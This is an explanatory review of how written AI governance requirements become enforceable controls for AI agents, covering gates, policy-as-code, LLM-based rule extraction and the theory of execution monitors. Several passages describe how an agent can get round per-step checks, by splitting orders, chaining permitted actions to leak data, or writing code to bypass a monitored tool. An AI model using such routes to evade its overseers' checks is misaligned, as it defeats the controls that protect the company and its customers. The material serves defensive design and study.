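# Translating Normative Requirements into Enforceable Rules for AI Systems and Their Operators

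## Norms, rules and controls: the basic terms

Laws, technical standards and company policies set out in prose how artificial intelligence (AI) systems should behave and what the people who run them must do. A written rule cannot block a payment by itself, so someone has to work out what it requires in a particular case, then build software or instruct staff to carry it out. Companies did this translation long before AI, for example when a bank turned its lending policy into limits in its computer systems. The work is harder now that AI systems place orders and change records without a person at each step.

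A company's policy might forbid its purchasing agent, an AI system that compares quotes and orders goods, to place orders above EUR 5,000 without human approval. Koch (2026) includes this as one of five requirements in a worked case in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*. The amount is illustrative, and no standard prescribes it. A new employee would understand the requirement at once and ask a colleague about unusual cases, but for software someone has to settle those cases in advance.

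The sentence leaves more undecided than it seems to. It does not specify whether any employee may approve a purchase or only the budget holder, or whether the person who wanted the goods may approve it. It also does not define an order. Two orders of EUR 3,000 to the same supplier on the same afternoon are each below the limit but together above it. An order for EUR 4,900 may exceed the limit once the supplier adds tax and delivery, and a price can rise after the approval. Finally, the sentence does not mention records, and without a record nobody can establish later that the approval came before the order. None of these gaps is hard to fill, but each requires a decision, and a programmer who makes that decision without asking is setting company policy.

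### From requirement to rule to control

The sentence in the policy is a normative requirement, which is a statement in a law, standard or policy of what must, may or must not happen. A rule restates the requirement so that a person or a program can use it to decide a given case. It specifies who acts, which action it covers, the condition under which it applies and the consequence.

Koch proposes writing every candidate control as a list of seven elements, κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. Filled in for the spending limit, the list might look like this:

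| Element | Meaning | The spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| a | who acts | the purchasing agent |
| x | type of action | submitting a purchase order |
| r | protected resource or outside effect | the company's money; a binding order with a supplier |
| φ | condition | total above EUR 5,000, tax and delivery included |
| δ | decision | escalate: hold the order until an authorised person approves it |
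| ε | evidence | approval token, requester's identity, time, entry in a log that nobody can alter |
| o | accountable owner | head of purchasing |

The approval token is data that exists only once the approver has agreed, so software can check for it before releasing the order. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025), a proposal for policy files that both people and programs can read, uses a similar format. Each rule has a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect, which must be to allow, deny or require escalation. Mavračić names one owner for the whole file, whereas Koch wants one for every control. Koch's version takes more work but makes it clearer whom to call when a particular rule goes wrong.

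A control is any technical or organisational measure that puts a requirement into effect. The check that holds the order is a control, and so is the training of the manager who approves it. Evidence is material, such as logs, audit reports and signed records, that shows afterwards which controls existed, whether they ran and what they did. The operator is the organisation that deploys an AI system, or the individual who runs or supervises it. The two have different duties, so it matters which one a text means. In the European Union's AI Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses a system, and a provider is one that develops a system or markets it under its own name. The Act uses "operator" for both, as well as for importers and distributors.

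### Why agents changed the problem

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to outside software, for example to send an email or issue a refund. A language model picks each call based on the task and what has happened so far. The steps taken up to a given moment form the execution path. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports observed paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

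When a system only answers questions, a filter or a reader can judge its text before anyone acts on it. An agent may already have caused harm by the time there is a text to read. The harm may also come from a combination of steps. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a company database and then sends an email to an outside address. The company permits both actions, and each is harmless by itself, but in that order they may leak confidential data. Ordinary access permissions do not prevent this, because the agent needs only those two permissions to leak the data. The two orders of EUR 3,000 have the same structure. An agent can also evade a rule this way without anyone planning it. For example, an agent that collects separate quotes for desks and chairs may well place separate orders.

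Other properties of agents add to the difficulty. The same agent may take different paths on two runs of the same task, so testers cannot verify a single fixed behaviour before release. An agent that can write code could write its own function for sending email and bypass the company's monitored email tool. Kaptein and colleagues consider this an emerging risk, since most agents in companies do not yet have unrestricted use of code. Agents can also delegate tasks to each other. In a bank that must keep its advisory and trading businesses apart, an advisory agent might read about a pending deal and then delegate a task to a trading agent. The trading agent's answer can leave the advisory agent with deal-related information from both sides, although neither agent has broken its own rules. Only a check that covers both agents' paths can find the violation.

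Kaptein and colleagues present a conceptual framework, with no experiments. One example is enough to prove their central point, that a check on isolated steps can miss a violation, but they do not measure how often agents in real companies commit violations of this kind. Some rules therefore need the execution path as one of their inputs. To apply the spending limit properly, software has to add up recent orders from the same supplier across all the company's purchasing agents, over a period that the policy must specify.

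### The EU AI Act in December 2026

Much of what a European company must require of its AI systems comes from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that grades systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The next level down covers high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. Ordinary purchasing is not a high-risk use, so the EUR 5,000 limit comes from the company's own policy, not the Act.

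The Act applies in stages. The dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* are these:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the duty to promote AI literacy, the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models, the models that can serve many different tasks |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties (Article 50); start of enforcement for these, the prohibitions, AI literacy and general-purpose models |
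| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; end of the transition period for marking AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products under Annex I |

Everything in the first four rows therefore applies in December 2026, but the high-risk duties do not. Papers from early 2026 give an earlier date for those duties. Kaptein and colleagues, writing in March, expected them in August 2026, which was correct at the time. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they would have started to apply. The postponed provisions include Article 14, on human oversight,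 and Article 26, on deployers' duties. The same regulation softened the literacy duty in Article 4, which now requires measures to support staff knowledge but does not guarantee a particular level of it.

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin on the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

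The European Parliament and Council delayed the duties because the technical standards and guidance that tell engineers how to satisfy the law were late. The national authorities that would supervise the duties were late too. The legislators concluded that applying the duties on time would have raised compliance costs too much to justify keeping the original date.

The United States has taken a voluntary approach. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged to the White House that they will have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027.

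### Management standards and company policy

Two further documents come up in almost every discussion of AI compliance. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the first, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the procedures an organisation uses to analyse its situation, plan its operations and keep evaluating its performance. Mavračić likens it to the older ISO standards for quality and information security. The second, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organises AI risk management under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Neither document is a law, but a customer or regulator may expect a company to follow one of them.

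These documents supply goals and procedures. A typical goal, in Koch's paraphrase, is to "ensure access is authorized and auditable". An auditor can ask whether the company has a procedure for that. But a program cannot use this goal to decide whether to release or hold an order for EUR 6,200, because the standard contains no amount, no list of approvers, and no format for expressing them. Koch concludes that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent runs without meaningful controls.

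Koch relied on public summaries of the ISO standards rather than reading them clause by clause, so individual clauses may well be more definite than Koch suggests. Mavračić reaches the same view of ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act, but has some interest in finding a gap, having written a format meant to fill it. Still, the point is hard to dispute for documents of this type. A standard that has to serve both hospitals and banks cannot name a spending limit, because any limit would be wrong for most of its users.

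Binding law can be just as open-ended. The AI Act's newest prohibition, on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, also covers systems that were not built to produce them. Providers may not market such a system if the forbidden output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The legislators suggest some safeguards, including refusal training (teaching the model to decline such requests), content filters and abuse detection, but they set no error rate for the filters. Instead they refer to the state of the art, which changes, and to whether the measures demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider has to turn these criteria into a test with a pass mark, and may have to defend that mark to an authority.

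Internal policy usually contains the specifics, such as approved suppliers, spending limits and the people who may sign. Mavračić describes obligations scattered across contracts, risk registers and process documents, where they gradually stop matching what the deployed system does. A company that wants enforceable rules therefore has to make general texts specific, and also find the specific rules it already has and check that they agree.

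### Automatic and human enforcement

Software, people or both can apply a rule. The main automatic control is the gate, software outside the model that checks a proposed action against fixed rules before it happens. Instructions and training make the model less likely to take forbidden actions, but do not block them. When checking a policy requires reading text rather than comparing numbers, a company may use a classifier judge, an AI model that decides whether another model's action or text breaks the policy.

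A compliance prompt shows a person a reminder, warning or approval request when they are about to act. Training criteria set out what people must know or demonstrate before they may operate or supervise a system. A monitoring indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, an owner and a required response, which managers use to track whether the organisation meets a requirement over time. Both software and people can allow a forbidden action, which is called a missed violation, or stop a permitted one, which is called a false block.

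The spending limit needs both sides, which is called a hybrid arrangement. A gate compares the total with EUR 5,000 and holds the order, and escalation then passes the decision to a person. Kaptein and colleagues warn against treating that person as the whole solution. Someone must still design the mechanism that determines when a request is sent and what information it includes, and a fleet of agents can generate more requests than its reviewers can seriously consider. The gate can confirm that an authorised manager approved this order before it left the company, but not that the manager read the quotes.

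## Extracting rules from laws, standards and company policies

The EUR 5,000 purchasing limit is a definite number, but it still leaves a programmer several decisions to make. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how much such decisions matter by asking 52 programmers to automate a speed limit. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a sensor recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute, and each programmer independently wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. Although all the programmers had exact figures for the car's speed and the limit, their programs' results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

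Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) quotes the researchers on one reason for the difference. A police officer with a speed gun takes a single reading, but a sensor in the car produces a continuous stream of readings, so the programmers had to decide whether a stretch of speeding was one offence or many. They also had to decide whether to allow a few miles per hour of tolerance, as most police officers do. Even with the cruise control set at the limit, the car exceeded it on hills.

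The programmers were students at the US military academy at West Point and had no legal training. Some of the spread may also come from the different instructions each group received. One group had to apply "the letter of the law", while another received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers wanted someone with rule-making authority to settle the details and warned against outsourcing the coding of law. They did not conclude that better programmers would solve the problem. When asked whether they would like to drive under their own programs, all the programmers said no except one, who would have agreed if she could add an exception for herself.

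The text of a rule may also differ from the rule people actually apply. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that legislators wrote many laws assuming that officials would sometimes be lenient. Red-light cameras often have a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of baseball's automated system for calling balls and strikes, found a deliberate gap between a clear written rule and the version the technology enforces. A purchasing department may likewise have accepted orders of EUR 5,050 for years, even though its written limit is lower. Whoever writes the software has to choose between the policy and the habit, and should first ask which one to enforce.

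### Eliciting rules from the people concerned

One way to have the right people make these decisions is to bring them together before anyone writes code. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a process for this, abbreviated to SLEEC. Its example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Its developers worked out two uses with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona: helping to cook a simple pasta dish, and calling for help after a fall or a fire.

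The process starts with the system's capabilities, meaning what it can perceive and do. Some capabilities create obligations. For example, a camera that can detect a fall can also film visitors, which raises a privacy question. The system may also need new capabilities to meet some of its obligations. A robot with a duty of care, for instance, needs a way to contact someone when the user is unwell.

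Ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, regulators, users and developers then identify the principles that should govern the system. They can draw on AI governance frameworks, professional codes, religious doctrine and local custom. A robot cannot directly sense a principle such as respect for autonomy, so the group looks for an observable proxy. The group chose the user's assent as the proxy for autonomy. The developers added a capability, `humanAssents`, that lets the robot ask whether the user wants help and interpret the answer with speech recognition.

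Finally, the group writes rules that connect the proxies to events and actions. The basic form is "when this happens, then do that", with an optional further condition and an optional time limit. An "unless" clause adds an exception and may state what to do instead. Here are three of the robot's rules, in plain words:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | the scheduled mealtime arrives | inform the user within 10 minutes | the user is occupied: remind them later |
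| R2 | the smoke detector goes off | call emergency support within 2 minutes | (no exception) |
| R3 | the robot detects a person on the floor | call emergency support within 4 minutes | the person does not assent: make no call for 4 minutes |

A program can evaluate R3 but not "respect autonomy". However, this proxy is narrower than the principle. When Calinescu and colleagues checked the rules, they found that R3 would leave an unconscious person without help, because that person cannot assent. The robot is also meant for people with cognitive impairments, and speech recognition cannot establish whether a confused person who says no after a fall understands the situation. The choice of proxy therefore deserves at least as much discussion as the wording of the rule.

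The group may have to change the system. If a rule needs information that the robot cannot obtain, the developers must add a capability, and if a capability causes too many problems, they may have to remove it. If the group cannot reach a stable combination of rules and capabilities, Calinescu and colleagues want the project to stop, and they consider such a cancellation a good outcome. A company that has already announced its product may find cancellation hard to accept.

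Elicitation leaves the decisions to people who can defend them, but it takes many specialists many hours. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate it with this one robot. They do not test whether another group, given the same principles, would arrive at similar rules, and the speed-limit experiment is a reason to doubt that it would.

### What "unless" means

Exceptions cause trouble even after everyone has agreed on them, because people use "unless" loosely. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) works out the logic of "unless" in SLEEC rules, using an example from a nursing home. A robot should open the curtains when a resident asks, unless the resident is undressed. In that case it leaves them closed and explains why, unless the resident is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

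Take the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Many readers will conclude that Ana misses the meeting if she is in Rome, but the sentence does not say so, and she might join remotely. Troquard and colleagues therefore read "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ: if ψ is false, φ holds. This leaves open what happens when ψ is true. The phrase "in which case χ" supplies the missing part:

φ unless ψ, in which case χ = (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ)

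If we apply the definition to both exceptions, the curtain rule becomes three separate conditions for a resident who has asked:

- If the resident is dressed, open the curtains.
- If the resident is undressed and not highly distressed, leave them closed and explain.
- If the resident is undressed and highly distressed, open them.

The same reading applies to "no orders above EUR 5,000 unless a manager approves". This forbids unapproved orders above that amount but does not require every approved order to go through. Another rule, such as one limiting purchases to approved suppliers, may still block an approved order. A programmer who makes the system release an order as soon as a manager approves it has added a rule that is not in the policy.

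An engineer has to make a rule's wording clear before it can be translated mechanically into logic. In the original curtain rule, "tells" means "asks" when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, but "says" when the robot tells the user that it cannot. The logic also does not determine how much distress counts as "highly distressed".

### Extracting rules with a language model

Workshops are practical for one robot with a limited set of tasks. A company that must follow the AI Act, a management standard and its own policies has hundreds of pages to get through. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, present a pipeline, Policy-to-Tests, that uses language models to turn such documents into structured rules. It has six steps:

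1. Software splits the document into paragraphs and keeps the section headings and citations. Datla and colleagues also tried single sentences, which lost qualifications in the surrounding text, and overlapping passages, which produced duplicate rules.
2. An optional filter selects passages that probably contain a requirement. It looks for words of obligation, named actors, numbers, deadlines and exceptions. This makes the next step cheaper, but it can miss duties that lack these cues or run across several bullet points.
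3. A language model rewrites each selected passage as one or more rules in a fixed format. A model then reviews the result for gaps and conflicts, and another makes small repairs. Further optional checks demand suitable evidence for each rule, search for contradictions with a logic solver, and paraphrase the source to see whether the extraction is fragile.
4. Software merges rules that express the same obligation in different words.
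5. A model judges whether each rule is testable, meaning that an objective pass-or-fail test exists, and names the kind of evidence the test would need.
6. If a test can rely on the system's inputs and outputs, a model writes sample prompts, some harmless and some intended to provoke a violation.

For example, Article 10(5) of the 2024 text of the AI Act sets conditions for using sensitive personal data to detect bias in high-risk systems. The pipeline extracted two rules, one about verifying that other data would not be enough and one about recording why, and then merged them. The table shows the main fields of such a rule. The actor and the requirement follow Datla and colleagues' example, and the other entries are illustrative.

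| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | AI Act, Article 10(5), with an identifier for the passage |
| Scope: actor | providers |
| Scope: data and context | special-category personal data; bias detection |
| Hazard | unnecessary use of sensitive data |
| Conditions | the provider wants to use such data to detect bias |
| Exceptions | none |
| Requirement | verify, and document, that synthetic, anonymised or other data would not suffice |
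| Evidence | the record of processing activities |
| Severity | high |
| Testability | yes; an auditor can check the records |

The source field lets a reviewer go back to the exact passage, and fluent or confident model output is no substitute for that. However, the format has no field for two of Koch's seven elements, the decision (such as blocking or escalating) and the accountable owner. Someone has to add both before the rule can become a control.

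Datla and colleagues ran the pipeline on four documents. The Privacy Rule of HIPAA, the US law on health information, governs how hospitals, insurers and others may use and disclose patient data.

| Document | Rules after merging | Judged testable | Testable from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8 to 15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 rules |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (parts of Map and Measure) | 117 | 43.6% | 7 rules |
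| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard, version 2 | 140 | 75.0% | 7 rules |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 77 | 85.7% | 31 rules |

Two thirds of the rules from the AI Act articles therefore have no clear pass-or-fail test, and none of the 51 can be tested just by giving the system inputs and looking at its outputs. Articles 8 to 15 cover matters such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, so a test has to examine records and procedures. Microsoft wrote its standard for its own teams, so it is unsurprising that more of its rules are testable than those of a general law. These percentages depend on which rules a model classified as testable, and four documents are too few to establish a pattern for laws in general.

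### How accurate the extracted rules are

Datla and colleagues write that the rules from their pipeline "closely match strong human baselines". To test this, they had two people annotate each passage independently and a senior reviewer settle the disagreements. They then measured coverage, the share of passages with rules in the human annotations for which the pipeline also produced at least one rule. Coverage ranged from 0.55 for the AI Act to 0.76 for HIPAA, so the pipeline missed 45% of these passages in the AI Act.

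Coverage measures only whether the pipeline found a rule in the right place. Field similarity compares the rules' contents, from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match, and these scores were between 0.24 and 0.30. A perfect score is not a realistic target, because a model assigned many of the scores and two good versions of a rule can differ in wording. Human annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule, but only 0.63 on whom the rule applied to. These figures are not directly comparable with the similarity scores, but similarity scores below 0.3 still do not support a claim of close agreement on what the rules say. The claim is more reasonable for finding the passages, where a score that accounts for both false and missed detections was between 0.75 and 0.84.

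A better model improved the results in a separate comparison that included the review and repair steps. GPT-4o-mini reached a coverage of 0.80 and a field similarity of 0.29, while the newer GPT-5-mini reached 0.94 and 0.39. Both are small models from 2025 or earlier, so a company that repeated the exercise today could expect to miss fewer passages. Errors in the contents of the extracted rules are a greater worry than missed passages. GPT-5-mini scored 0.43 on conditions, the field that determines when a rule applies, and the pipeline sometimes confuses "may", "should" and "shall".

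The pipeline cost between $3.50 and $6.50 per document and took at most three hours, whereas Datla and colleagues estimate that an experienced annotator needs five to eight minutes per rule, or about 12 to 19 hours for Microsoft's standard. But a reviewer who has to compare every field with the source will use up some of the time saved. Someone also has to read the passages from which no rule was extracted, because checking the extracted rules won't reveal any that the pipeline missed.

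### Do extracted rules improve behaviour?

Datla and colleagues also tested whether such rules change what a system does. They took three rules from the HIPAA Privacy Rule: use health information only as the law permits, do not use genetic information for underwriting, and disclose payments for marketing. They programmed these as checks on an AI assistant's answers and compared the assistant with an identical one without the checks. Both received 60 prompts, of which 20 were ordinary requests, 20 disguised a forbidden request and 20 were compositional, combining several parts. A classifier judged whether each answer broke a rule.

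| Prompts | Violation rate without checks | Violation rate with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Disguised | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Compositional | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| All | 0.34 | 0.05 |

The improvement is large, and almost all of it comes from prompts written to get around the rules. But the experiment used only three of the 77 rules. All three can be tested from inputs and outputs, which isn't true of any rule from the AI Act articles. The experiment also counted only violations, so an assistant that refused every question about health data would have scored perfectly. The figures therefore don't show how many permitted answers the checks blocked.

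### Translating directly into a policy language

A programmer still has to turn a structured rule into something that a gate can run. Some systems skip translation and give the policy text to a classifier judge as its prompt. Others translate prose directly into policy-as-code, which is policy written in a formal language that software can evaluate. For example, *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues) compiles policy documents into guard code that runs before an agent uses a tool, and demonstrates this on airline customer-service tasks.

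*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, translates agent instructions into Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon. The software first generates a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools. The schema lists the actions and data that a policy may mention, so a model cannot invent tools. A language model then writes candidate policies. A deterministic checker rejects those with syntax errors, unknown names or contradictions, while a second model assesses whether the policies match the meaning of the original text. The comments go back to the first model, which tries again.

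Mondl and colleagues tested automatic translation of a policy into Cedar rules on recorded runs of agents that work with electronic medical records. Hong and colleagues had written a policy of 88 rules for these tasks and coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues translated the whole policy and replayed the runs to see which ones Cedar would have blocked. With the hand-coded rules already in force, Cedar still blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 runs with prompts meant to cause violations. Mondl and colleagues attribute this to the parts of the policy that nobody had coded.

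That reading is plausible, but a hospital should worry about the results on ordinary tasks, where Cedar blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The two policies that fired most often require the agent to restate which patient it is dealing with and to obtain confirmation before changing anything. The agents may have broken these rules nearly every time, since the benchmark was built to measure whether they could finish tasks and had no safety policy of its own. In practice, the hospital would still have a safe agent that changes almost nothing. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the translation enforced, not how useful the agent remained, though they warn that developers switch off protections that are too strict.

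The automatic translation was also incomplete. In ordinary runs where the agent used raw web requests, Hong and colleagues' 23 hand-coded rules found violations in 39.0%, but Cedar blocked only 30.3%, so some runs must have broken a hand-coded rule without triggering a translated one. Mondl and colleagues point out that Cedar can stop tool calls but cannot stop an agent that only gives a bad answer. A model also copied some of the policies from the code of Hong and colleagues' server, because the policy text lacked the necessary detail.

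### Amazon's translator

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a translator of this kind to its customers. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced it on 3 March 2026 as part of AgentCore, a service for running AI agents. The customer writes a rule in English, the service converts it to Cedar, and a gate then checks each tool call against it. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* uses the example of a refund agent that may process refunds of less than $500. With the long identifiers shortened, the result looks like this:

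```
permit (user, action == process_refund, gateway == refund-gateway)
when { username == "refund-agent" && amount < 500 };
```

Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, so with this one line, no other user can issue refunds and a refund of exactly $500 fails, unless another policy allows it. AWS tells customers to name the user, the tool and the condition, and gives "when the amount is reasonable" as an example of a condition to avoid. The advice is sound, but it leaves the customer to do the hard part of the translation before the software starts.

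Cedar evaluates each request without considering earlier ones. An agent could therefore issue two $400 refunds for the same purchase, just as the purchasing agent could split its order. AWS later added a second language, Dogwood, which can refer to past events. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* translates a rule that a refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval from the last 30 minutes. The resulting policy forbids the refund unless the record contains an approval for the same charge within that time. If the policy didn't compare charge numbers, a supervisor's approval of one refund would also allow another.

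The Dogwood translator splits compound sentences into single rules, sets aside any the language cannot express, translates the rest and checks them with a compiler. It makes choices that the customer may not notice. For a $50,000 cap on transfers, AWS's example counts attempted transfers as well as completed ones, because the source text did not specify which. For a rule against Social Security numbers in dispute descriptions, it uses a default confidence threshold of 0.2. Both choices may be sensible, but they are the same sort of decision that the 52 programmers made about speeding tickets. The compiler cannot detect a poor choice because it checks only the policy's form and the names in it. AWS returns each policy next to its source sentence and asks the document's owner to compare them. Neither of its two guides gives an error rate for the translations.

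The translator returns a separate list of the rules it sets aside. One example is a duty to act in the customer's best financial interest, which does not specify an action that a gate could check. Another is a daily limit on a customer's transfers across several sessions, because Dogwood uses only the history of the current session. The purchasing limit has the same problem, since a Dogwood policy does not add up orders that two agents place in separate sessions.

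## Deciding what a machine can enforce and what people must judge

The rules that AWS's translator sets aside include the daily transfer limit and the duty to act in the customer's best interest. A gate could enforce the limit with better records, which an engineer could supply. It could not enforce the duty even with complete records, because someone still has to judge what is best for each customer. The company must follow both rules, so it has to decide which requirements a gate will enforce and which people will judge.

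### Koch's method

Koch proposes five steps for this. A company extracts an objective from a standard or policy and rewrites it as a control with seven elements. It then scores how well software could enforce the control while the agent is running, decides where in the organisation the control belongs, and names the evidence and the owner. For the rule that the purchasing agent may order only from approved suppliers, the list of elements looks like this:

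κ = ⟨purchasing agent; create a purchase order; supplier record; supplier is on the approved list; allow or deny; signed record of the decision; purchasing department⟩

These are, in order, the actor, action, resource, condition, decision, evidence and owner. Under this rule, unlike the spending limit, the gate denies an order to an unlisted supplier without escalating it to anyone. Koch also allows controls that rewrite an action or only log it.

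Six criteria then help to determine whether a gate is the right place for the control:

| Criterion | Favours a gate | Counts against a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | the harm must be stopped before the action | people can assess the harm only afterwards |
| Observability | software can see the relevant facts in advance | key facts are missing or emerge later |
| Determinacy | the policy fits into a crisp rule | the policy needs open-ended interpretation |
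| Need for judgment | little social or ethical judgment | human judgment is central |
| Reversibility | mistakes are hard to undo | someone can correct the action later |
| Clarity of evidence | logs show what happened and who was responsible | the evidence is ambiguous |

Koch calls the criteria heuristic and gives them no weights. The accompanying text adds that people must be able to tolerate the intervention in daily work, but the table has no row for this condition. It should have one, because the translated hospital policy that blocked nearly every attempt to change a record consisted largely of precise, observable rules and could have scored well on all six criteria.

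Koch applies the method to five requirements for the purchasing agent:

| Requirement | Suitability for a gate | Where Koch places it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order only from approved suppliers | high | restricted supplier directory; check of the supplier's ID before each order | signed trace of the look-up, decision and order |
| Obtain human approval above EUR 5,000 | high | approval gate that checks the amount and the approver's authority | approval token, requester, time, permanent log |
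| Access only the systems needed for purchasing | high to medium | restricted credentials; permission check for each tool | permissions issued, access log, denied actions |
| Rank suppliers in a fair, explainable and contestable way | low | design of the ranking; audits; human review of exceptions | audit reports, explanation template, register of exceptions |
| Make every action that changes something attributable and replayable | medium to high | logging during the run; storage and replay afterwards | full trace of actors, tool calls, results and policy decisions |

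A gate can easily enforce the approved-supplier rule because someone in purchasing assessed each supplier's prices, reliability and finances before adding it to the list. The gate only looks up an ID, so it will keep approving a supplier that became insolvent last week until someone updates the list. Koch also recommends giving the agent only purchasing tools and limited credentials, since a gate has less to check when the agent can do less.

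With the spending limit, by contrast, a manager has to judge each approval request. The difficult word in the third requirement is "necessary". An engineer interprets it once, when issuing the agent's credentials, and software can then check each attempted access against the list of permissions.

Supplier ranking scores low because "fair and contestable" is too open-ended to turn into a check that runs before each action. Software can still enforce part of the requirement. For example, a company could forbid the use of a supplier's nationality in the ranking, and a program could enforce this by removing that field from the data. But a ranking can satisfy that rule and still be unfair to new suppliers. Contestability also requires a person who will hear complaints and has the power to change the result.

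The last requirement needs software to record each action as it happens, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later, and to support replay and review afterwards. A gate can help by refusing any action that it cannot log.

Koch proposes the method but has not tested it empirically. One author made the ratings in the purchasing case, so they don't show whether two companies, or two departments of one company, would rate the same requirement alike. After the speed-limit experiment, that agreement would be the first thing to test. Koch suggests other questions, including whether the control preserves the meaning of the original objective and how many harmless actions it blocks. A rule in the wrong place counts as a design failure even if the software executes it correctly.

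### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Koch's criteria partly draw on a theoretical result from computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which policies an execution monitor can enforce. An execution monitor checks each step of a program and stops the program when the next step would violate the policy. It can use the steps taken so far, but it has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. A gate that checks an agent's tool calls before they run has the same limits.

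Let Π be the set of runs that a system can produce, and let p be the monitor's test of a single run, so that p(σ) means that run σ is acceptable. A policy P is enforceable by such a monitor only if it meets three conditions:

1. P(Π) holds exactly when p(σ) holds for every σ in Π. The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with others.
2. If p(τ) is false for a finite path τ, then p(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. Nothing that happens later can repair a violation.
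3. If p(σ) is false, then p is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some i. Every violation becomes visible after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are safety properties, a technical term for requirements that something bad never happens. One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file yet. A monitor that keeps this record would also catch the agent that reads a company database and then emails an outside address.

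*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to AI agents that use tools and shows that no gate can enforce a policy requiring every payment to be followed eventually by a confirmation. A gate that allows the payment cannot take the money back if no confirmation comes, while a gate that blocks it also stops the runs in which the confirmation would have arrived. Waiting for a violation doesn't help either, because the confirmation could always still come later, so the agent has never definitely broken the rule.

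A deadline helps with this. Schneider gives the example of a requirement that a system must not deny anyone a resource forever. This is not a safety property, but a maximum waiting time is, because a violation is certain once that time has passed. Similarly, a company could require confirmation within 24 hours. Schneider adds that monitors cannot enforce every safety property, and the deadline suggests why. A gate can detect that 24 hours have passed and block the next payment, but it cannot stop time from passing or write the supplier's confirmation.

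Alternatively, the company could require the confirmation before the payment. A gate can enforce this stricter rule, and any run that satisfies it also satisfies the original one. However, the gate now blocks payments to suppliers who confirm only after they have the money, which the original rule permitted. Schneider points out the extreme case of such strictness, a policy that never lets a violation through because it permits no runs at all.

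Some policies fail the first condition because they require a comparison between runs. Schneider's example is information flow, meaning what an observer can infer about secret data from a system's behaviour. Suppose an agent sends a supplier the message "We can wait until March." Whether this reveals the company's confidential budget depends on whether the agent would have written something else if the budget had been different. The message alone is not enough to determine this, so a monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as no outside messages after the agent has read the budget. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) treats limits on the purpose for which an agent may use data as information-flow policies, and concludes that guardrails, which are execution monitors, cannot enforce them.

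The same reasoning helps to explain the low score for fair supplier ranking. On one common understanding, a ranking is fair if a supplier would have received the same place under a different name or owner. A gate in the middle of a live run cannot check this, because a single run does not contain that information. An auditor can run the ranking twice with the names swapped and compare the results. This is a better reason for Koch's choice of design work and audits for this requirement than the vagueness of the word "fair".

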